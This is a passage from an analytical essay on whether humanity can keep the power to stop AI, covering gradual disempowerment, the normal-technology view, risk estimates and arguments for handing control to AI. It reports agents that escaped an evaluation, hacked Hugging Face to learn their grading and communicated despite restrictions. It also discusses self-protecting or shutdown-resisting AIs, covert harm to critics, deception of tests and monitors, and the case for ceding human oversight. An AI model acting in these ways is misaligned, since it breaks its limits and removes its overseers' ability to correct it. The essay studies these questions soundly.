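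His most practical example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen whenever the factory acts faster than its owner learns, even if the factory has no intelligence and nobody has become dependent on it.

Speed and dependence can make each other worse. A bank that uses AI to trade because people are too slow can't easily go back to human traders, and their slowness also makes it hard for the bank to check the AI.

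### Why institutions serve people

The fullest modern version of this view deals with whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence through ordinary, incremental progress in AI, even if no AI sought power and each followed its instructions. They make six claims.

1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
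2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
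5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A rich company can use its money to change the law, for example, and then use the law to become richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

The second claim is the original part of the argument. People influence a government by voting, but also by being its taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. This second kind of influence is harder to see because no government has ever managed without them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have done terrible things, but argue that even the worst of them needed people. Those people therefore had some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

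**The economy.** In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them few other tasks to move to. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be a reliable sign that workers were safe.

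The resulting disempowerment could be mild or severe. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or welfare payments, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy appears to be booming.

**Culture.** Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, only people could spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas. One early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting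 could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but its behaviour spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

AI systems can also offer unlimited patience and affection, which many people cannot get from others. As more of social life happens through AI, people give up more by avoiding it.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, which has historically given rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. An AI-run police force would also be less likely to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and it could use surveillance to stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI what laws to pass,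 how to write them and what existing laws mean.

The oil comparison shows that a government's source of income matters, but not how much. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in that source. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and army, while the argument is about a state that would not need people for those jobs.

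### How the losses reinforce one another

If the economy stopped serving people, they might hope to correct it through the state, or to correct the state through public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The first is that harmful influence can spread through these channels as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking.

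A second reason is that using one system to repair another, such as the state to repair the economy, can shift the problem to the first. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the government for money, while the government no longer depends on them for taxes. That weakens their influence over the state and increases its power over them. Similarly, a government that protects people from harmful AI content gains more control over what they read.

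Finally, similar incentives exist everywhere. Companies want lighter regulation, governments want an advantage over other governments, and some people with close relationships with chatbots want others to stop disapproving of these relationships. These efforts can all reduce human influence without anyone coordinating them.

The argument is about human influence in general, but it applies to stopping AI because any large shutdown has to go through these institutions. People who have lost their economic and political influence may be unable to bring about a shutdown even if every data centre has a working power switch. They would probably find it hardest to withdraw a system from service or stop development across the field.

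Dependence on AI does not by itself make people unable to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that civilisation could fail, notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the first loss, but their case for the second depends on strong feedback between systems, and they do not measure how strong that feedback is.

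### A model of when stopping no longer pays

A model with made-up numbers shows why timing matters so much to this view. Suppose that stopping an AI would do 2 units of harm to society in the first year, and that this harm grows by half each year as people lose skills and businesses build on the system. Suppose people also judge that letting the AI continue would do 8 units of harm. Stopping it is worthwhile as long as doing so causes less than 8 units of harm.

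| Year | Cost of stopping if it grows by half a year | Worth stopping? | Cost of stopping if it grows by a tenth a year | Worth stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 2.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.5 | Yes | 2.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 6.75 | Yes | 2.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 10.1 | No | 2.9 | Yes |

Stopping the AI is worthwhile through year four but not in year five. People can still switch it off in year five, but declining to do so is not a mistake, because stopping would then mean a loss of 10.1 and continuing means a loss of 8. Their mistake was waiting, since they could have stopped in the first year with a loss of only 2.

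Fallback systems change the result. If staff keep practising the old methods and the cost of stopping grows by only a tenth each year, stopping is still worthwhile in year five and remains so until year fifteen. The model leaves out the cost of keeping those fallbacks ready, and that cost is why a business under pressure might let them lapse.

Doubt about the harm shortens the time in which stopping is worthwhile. If people think there is only a 50% chance that the AI will cause the harm, the expected harm from continuing is 4, and stopping is worthwhile in year two but not in year three. If conclusive evidence arrives in year five, it is too late. Wiener's bottle factory has the same problem, but here stopping also becomes harder every month.

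In the model, the harm from continuing stays at 8. If it also grew by half each year, stopping would be worthwhile however long people waited. So the view holds only if people's dependence on AI grows faster than the danger they see in continuing.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

The model also treats society as one decision-maker. Suppose instead that there are two rival countries in year one, and that both suffer the harm of 8 if either continues. If both stop, each loses 2. If only one stops, it loses 2 and still suffers the harm, for a total of 10, compared with 8 if it had continued. Each country would therefore stop if it were confident that the other would, but not otherwise. An agreement that both can verify would solve this problem.

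If a country that continues alone also gains an advantage worth 7, its net loss is 8 − 7 = 1, which is less than the 2 it would lose by stopping alongside its rival. Each country then does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops, even though both would prefer stopping together to continuing together. An agreement would therefore need penalties as well as verification.

Kulveit and colleagues expect real incentives to be at least as difficult. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business as a result. If some countries give up the benefits of AI to keep their citizens in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least say. Limits on AI also mean losing some of its benefits, and the greater the loss, the more companies gain by evading the limits. So Kulveit and colleagues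 regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems that work alone. Such a team might win business because it is more efficient, even if its work reflects its members' values less well than it would without AI.

### Whether people would adapt or push back

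When Joy took the Kaczynski passage and similar predictions to his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about humans merging with robots, but many people would say the same about depending on AI. He may well be right that people would get used to it, but they could still lose control, because people who are used to an arrangement have less reason to resist it.

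A stronger objection is that people would not get used to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, whereas in the history of technology people have often organised, objected and changed its course. Following the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. People might form movements against AI long before they became helpless, and countries might adopt it at very different speeds.

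This is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain how an AI-run state could suppress it, and such a state appears late in their scenario. Earlier on, governments would still need human workers and soldiers, so strikes and protests would still put pressure on them. Stopping AI would also be least disruptive then. But Jedlička does not predict that resistance would succeed, and includes attachment to AI and lock-in among the forces involved. Jedlička instead forecasts sudden social upheaval, which the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off.

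*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed online critique, argues that an AI takeover or a coup might leave no chance to respond, but a gradual process gives people time to study it and, if it went far enough, strong reason to fix it. They could also use powerful AI to help. This would be reassuring if the difficulty of acting stayed roughly level. In the invented model, people also learn more each year, but the difficulty of acting on what they have learned grows faster.

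### Whether laws could keep people in charge

Even if people stop earning wages, someone will still own the AI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own and operate all the AI systems, the profits go to people, so they don't lose income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI could invest on people's behalf, and that if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

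*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expresses similar confidence in the law. It suggests that taxing AI may do less economic damage than taxing people, since an AI may have no leisure to choose over work. For other kinds of disempowerment, it relies on politics: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." People probably will keep these formal powers, but the dispute is about whether a vote would still change what a government does once it no longer needs the voters.

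Jan Kulveit replied to the online critique in its comments. He argued that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so these remedies rely even more on the state. He also doubted that formal power would keep producing real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

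Another commenter objected that the example supports the opposite conclusion, because British kings did not lose their power slowly or subtly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II, and the French Revolution gave the remaining monarchs a strong reason to cooperate. If people gave up power as reluctantly as the Stuarts did, someone would notice. The comparison still shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

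The critique also proposes a way to make people less dependent on the government's goodwill. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. The state would then not have to decide every year whether to support them. Citizens would still need the state to protect their investments, but it also has to protect those of the rich, who would presumably object if it stopped.

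### Whether a loyal AI would warn its users

If researchers succeed in making AI that serves its users faithfully, a president or chief executive could ask it whether current policies were leading to disaster and get a truthful answer. This point is central to the critique in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Because a small number of countries and companies lead in AI, a few dozen people might be enough to agree on a change of course, and they would have excellent advice. The critique argues that it is hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies would all let themselves become powerless.

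Kulveit answers that this overestimates how much power such people have even now. In his view, the person in charge of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and could go on doing so after the people at the top held power in name only. The critic then asked why those people would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's answer seems more convincing for large bureaucracies, where no one person can change much, than for a company whose founder can still rewrite the AI's instructions.

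Duvenaud worries instead that a warning may not help. Even if everyone's personal AI is completely loyal, competition could produce a race to the bottom. In the two-country example with an advantage of 7, a loyal adviser would correctly tell each country that it does better by continuing. The adviser might also help negotiate a treaty with penalties. One of the two sides' main disagreements is whether AI would make such treaties easier to reach.

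People might also not want to hear the warning. The critique tries to make the strongest case for the view it opposes. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Companies stop offering blunter systems because they make the companies look bad, and eventually the companies believe their own assurances. The critique describes this as more persuasive than expected, but still not very likely. It argues that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that this honesty might carry over to other subjects, and that companies could use a truthful version internally.

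Its overall guess is that a world in which AI is loyal but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kaczynski's passage also described concentration of power. He thought that if people kept control of the machines, it would be "in the hands of a tiny elite" who would no longer need anyone else's work. Humanity could then still stop AI, but almost no one would have a say in the decision.

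## The view that people will keep the power to stop AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies transform society over decades, and people and institutions shape how this happens.

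### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Ranking mice, humans and a future AI by intelligence is therefore a poor guide to which of them will control the others.

On this account, people lose control of an AI in two steps. First, its growing capabilities give it more power, such as access to a bank's payment system. Then it uses that power against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the AI goals that make its power harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. No system, however clever, can move money without access to an account, and whoever granted that access can revoke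 it.

That is true only if the barriers hold. In an incident that came to light in summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Nobody had granted them that access. In an older sceptical reply, the Internet Governance Project argued that "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs". People set these agents' task but did not choose hacking as the way to do it.

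Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with an unaided person. They argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it, except in a few activities such as chess, where speed matters so much that the person can add almost nothing. An engineer deciding whether to shut down a suspicious system could use other AI tools to check its claims. This is a good reply to Hinton's comparison with a three-year-old, as long as the tools are trustworthy. In *AI 2027*, the committee loses its chance to stop Agent-5 partly because Agent-5 built the tool for inspecting AI systems.

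### Slow adoption

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a company releasing an AI model and people using it. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

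Radiology is a favourite example because Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a claim he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. But Ethan Zuckerman reports in *Prospect* (2025) that it also employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

Slow adoption helps people keep control because organisations tend to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory. Bostrom's treacherous turn describes an AI that recognises the test and behaves well in order to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers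 can examine the inside of a model, which is not possible with a human suspect, and better AI also helps them detect deception.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption also does more to answer fears of a takeover than fears of dependence. Electricity spread over decades, under human direction, and no modern country could now give it up. If AI follows the same course, people would have plenty of time to correct its faults but could still end up unable to live without it.

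### Control between the model and the world

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that sit between the model and whatever it could damage. Engineers already use many of these controls for other machines and software. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve everything an AI does, because that removes most of the benefit of automation. As a result, either the person approves actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

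In the hospital from the first section, the scheduling system would have access to the operating lists but not to the engineer's private messages, so it could not use them for blackmail. Staff could reverse any change it made. A separate program would halt the scheduler if cancellations passed a set limit, and the hospital would switch to a simple rule, such as keeping yesterday's order. A weaker but more reliable AI could watch the scheduler for odd behaviour. None of these measures depends on the scheduler having good goals.

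Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to pay for such measures mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best example is self-driving cars, an industry led by Waymo, which has a reputation for caution. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Proponents of this view themselves cite social media as a counterexample. A car crash has an obvious victim and an obvious manufacturer, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and neither customers nor regulators have forced the companies to change much. Manipulation and dependence look more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, because a user who has slowly come to rely on a chatbot has no obvious injury to show a regulator. Market pressure would therefore probably be weakest against the harms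 that matter most here.

### What an AI would still need from people

Any AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the stoppages, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, but restarting a job on other machines does not repair the broken one. An AI that killed or alienated its technicians would eventually run out of working computers, unless it had robots and factories to make more.

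This is a strong argument against an AI acting alone, but it is much weaker when the technicians or their employer want the AI to keep running. It also gives little reason to think that people could stop AI development everywhere. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a post on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Kapoor notes that the world could limit nuclear weapons, at enormous expense, because they require enriched uranium. Kapoor argues that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and a rival country can match the leading systems within months. So the best-known sceptics are optimistic about controlling AI systems in use, but they do not think governments could reliably keep others from building them. They also do not want governments to try, because they fear that this would concentrate power.

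To avoid being shut down, an AI would also have to persuade people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do this meaningfully better than trained humans. They are unimpressed by experiments in which people lose nothing by changing their minds, or lose a £20 bonus that goes to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human abilities to their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant human ability improved by training and tools, not biological ability alone.

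Their prediction that people will keep the power to stop AI could be right, but that power would give little protection if people were reluctant to use it. An engineer who shuts down a profitable system over a false alarm may lose their job, and a president who does so may lose an election. In such cases, keeping the system running serves both the AI's goal and the person's interests, at least for the moment, so the AI only has to supply reasons for what the person already prefers.

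Another hope is that rival AI systems would expose one another. Suppose ten systems from different companies monitor an AI, and each has a 30% chance of noticing when it lies. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice 97% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data, the figure could be as low as 30%. The agents in the 2026 incidents did not expose one another, and some used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. But they all belonged to OpenAI and were working on evaluations, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what competitors' systems would do.

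### Giving up a technology in use

Societies sometimes withdraw a useful technology because they think it is too dangerous. In 2010, Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power. After the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set deadlines for the others. The last three shut down in April 2023.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, gives an early estimate of the cost, about $12 billion a year. Coal replaced much of the lost power, and more than 70% of the cost came from deaths due to dirtier air. A rich democracy was therefore willing to bear a heavy loss, possibly heavier than the danger justified, to give up a technology it relied on for electricity.

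AI could be harder to give up than nuclear power. Germany took 12 years to close its reactors and could burn coal in the meantime, but a hospital that no longer had human schedulers might have no substitute for AI. Germany also had little reason to fear that France would overtake it by keeping its own reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because accidents at a power station mostly harm the country that runs it. They expect the same to be true of accidents with civilian AI. They leave out military AI, which a government would probably be most afraid to give up before its rivals did.

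### A chain of six steps

Many sceptics think that too many things would have to go wrong together for AI to cause a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, tried to estimate how likely that is. He split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

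| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
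| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5%. Halving any one of the figures lowers it to 2.6%. Only the third and fifth figures, both 40%, can double without passing 100%, and doubling either one raises the result to 10.3%. Lowering both to 10% gives 0.3%. So two people could agree on four of the steps, differ moderately on the other two and reach very different estimates of the danger. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

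The fifth step is closest to the question of whether people could still stop AI. Carlsmith was alarmed by the risk, but his 40% estimate for this step implies a 60% chance that people would prevent permanent disempowerment even after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

One reply to the sceptics is that the steps are correlated, which makes Carlsmith's figures hard to judge. Multiplying them is still valid, because each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone thinks the pessimists and the sceptics are equally likely to be right about AI, and that each of six steps has a 90% chance if the pessimists are right and a 50% chance if the sceptics are. The average for each step is 70%, and six steps at 70% multiply to 12%. The correct answer is 27%, the average of 53% (six steps at 90%) and 1.6% (six steps at 50%). Using 70% throughout is a mistake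 because the first few steps coming true would be evidence for the pessimists, so the figures for later steps should be higher.

The effect of cautious estimates can also build up over a long argument. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by a tenth of its value gives a result of 8.3%, while lowering each by a tenth gives 3%. The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list of claims, which includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding steps makes an argument look less likely, although a step that is almost certain given the others hardly changes the result.

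There is also more than one way to lose control. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI that seeks power because of problems with its goals, and leaves out the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If two independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of losing control through at least one of them would be 9.75%. A sceptic who finds a weak step in the argument for one route has reason to think that route less likely, but not the others.

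Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable record or an exact model of AI catastrophe. They think such estimates are personal judgements that policymakers should not rely on. Their argument seems a good reason to doubt the precision of Carlsmith's result. It is equally a reason to distrust claims that the probability is close to zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of their own.

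### Whether useful power is power an AI would seek

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on the blog *Reflective Altruism*, that Carlsmith gives too little support for the instrumental convergence thesis as it applies to power. The argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of that thesis. Most people would find a billion dollars useful, but few organise their lives around getting it, and fewer would overthrow a government for it. Similarly, an AI might find power useful without seeking it, or seek some power without trying to take it from everyone else.

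Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the leading theorems fall short of what the argument for catastrophe requires. One difficulty is that "power" in such work can mean little more than keeping options open. A robot that avoids a dead end in a maze seeks power in this sense without reducing anyone's control over it.

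This is a stronger objection than LeCun's point that machines have no survival instinct, because it applies even if staying switched on would help an AI with its task. The hacking of Hugging Face is some evidence against it, because those agents sought access that nobody had given them in order to achieve a narrow goal, as the weak version of instrumental convergence predicts. They did not try to disempower anyone, so the incident is little evidence for the strong version.

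### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys of AI researchers usually combine loss of control with its worst consequences in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 10%.

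Other researchers in the survey answered a broader question, about the chance that future AI advances of any kind would cause the same outcome, and their median was 5%. Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the median for the narrower question should not have been higher. Mentioning control apparently made the danger easier to imagine. The answers are good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence of how likely it is. They also don't cover milder cases, in which people could no longer withdraw an AI but went on living well.

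Skilled forecasters have been less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Extinction is a narrower question than loss of control, because humanity could lose control of AI and survive. Both groups also answered several years ago, before AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

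### How the sceptics have changed their minds

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without making its goals safe did not "even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, they called it an unsolved problem in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They still think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They are also "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with more capable agents, but only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

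They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and therefore how quickly it could become good at hacking. Perhaps the most important correction is to their original argument that AI causes harm once people put it to use, which leaves many chances to step in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that does damage before its maker releases it.

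Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another of their predictions, that danger would become visible gradually. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, they were still far from causing serious harm when the public learned about them, and the public reacted fiercely. This is encouraging because people can act on such a warning. But investigators can only describe the agents they caught, so any that hid their tracks well would be missing from the evidence.

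Recent progress has had less effect on some of the other sceptical arguments. Computers still need people to maintain them, and AI's improved hacking ability does not show that it could persuade a determined official to act against their own interests. Germany's decision is also still relevant, although each new use of AI may make a similar decision harder.

Much of the view now depends on whether AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor granted in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if it did, but argued that laws, institutions and other outside limits would still restrain such a system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. Thorstad doubts that there will be one, and argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*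 (2024) that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks would slow the process.

In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil, who does not expect full automation until about 2040, still put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) remarks that the two agreed on more than he had expected. Both estimates are for the kind of event that Narayanan treats as the exception, not for people losing control.

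## The view that giving up the power to stop AI could be right

Some writers doubt that the power to stop AI is worth having, although people who fear losing it and people who expect to keep it usually agree that it is. These writers argue that if an AI cared about people and governed better than they do, people might be right to put it in charge, even if they could never reverse the decision. The AI industry usually calls this "handover".

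### Asimov's benevolent Machines

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the clearest early statement of the idea. In 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines each run the economy of one region of the Earth, and famine and unemployment are over. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, learns that the Machines have begun to make small errors. The people hurt by the errors have ties to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects that its members are trying to make the Machines look bad by disobeying their instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement.

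The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's First Law forbids robots to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole and concluded that humanity needs them. So they protect themselves by doing a little harm to a few opponents, and keep quiet about it because people would be angry. Disobeying the Machines doesn't help, because they expect it and allow for it in their next instructions.

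Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had a say, because economic forces and the struggle for resources always decided what people did. She adds that the Machines at least understand those forces and have ended war.

Calvin's reply shows that human control was always limited, but a farmer who depends on the weather can still plant a different crop, and the weather does not work against farmers who complain. The story also guarantees that the Machines are good, which makes giving up control easier to defend. Byerley can observe only a series of unexplained errors that hurt the Machines' critics, and he would observe the same thing if the Machines were seeking power.

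### Hinton's caring AI

At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton argued that AI companies were wrong to try to build systems that submit to people. In his view, any capable AI agent will soon aim to stay alive and gain more control, and one much smarter than people will get around any attempt to keep it submissive. He suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

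Hinton expected most such AIs to keep the instinct to care for people even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die. This is an example of Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their present goals. That tendency would make a misaligned AI hard to correct, but it would also lead an AI that cares about people to keep caring about them.

Hinton admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thought he had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperation between people and AI. Yann LeCun called the proposal a simplified version of his own, in which AI can pursue only the goals people give it, within built-in limits. But one of those limits is submission to humans,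 which Hinton expects to fail.

People would also have less control over a motherly AI than the comparison suggests. A baby can get its mother's attention by crying, but it can't dismiss or overrule her, and a good mother takes scissors away from her baby even if it cries. A caring AI might likewise refuse, for people's own good, to be switched off, as Asimov's Machines do. Hinton's proposal also has no obvious stage at which humanity would begin to make its own decisions, as children do when they grow up.

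### Whether control is good in itself

Hinton would give up control because he thinks people can't keep it, while the philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether they should always want it. In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) observes that writers such as Bostrom and Russell treat control over AI as something to maximize. Elsewhere, the value of control depends on what people control. Most people admire self-control but think it wrong to want complete control over another person, as a slave owner does. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over AI is clearly good and when there is something wrong with wanting it.

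Nyholm thinks that whether we should want full control over an AI depends partly on what the AI is like. The more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want full control over it, at least symbolically, because such control represents a relationship that would be wrong between people. If an AI is more like part of its user, as in the Erewhonian theory that machines are extra limbs, controlling it might count as self-control and even be a virtue.

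In a 2023 reply, Vacek argued that something isn't wrong merely because it represents control over a person, since even considerable control over a real person is often acceptable. Parents control small children, and courts confine violent offenders. Control over humanoid robots, on Vacek's view, could be acceptable too. Chin and colleagues understand Vacek to favour limited but considerable control over AI.

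The two positions differ less on stopping AI than they first appear to. Nyholm is concerned with complete control, which is much more than the power to stop something. An employer can dismiss a worker without controlling what the worker thinks or does at home. So a person could accept Nyholm's whole argument and still want a working off switch, unless the AI has a welfare that switching it off would harm.

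### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios brought the idea of handover to a much wider audience with the article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes their reasoning, if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

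Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees hold this view. The article also quoted an Anthropic slide that had come out in a lawsuit. The slide, from several years earlier, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

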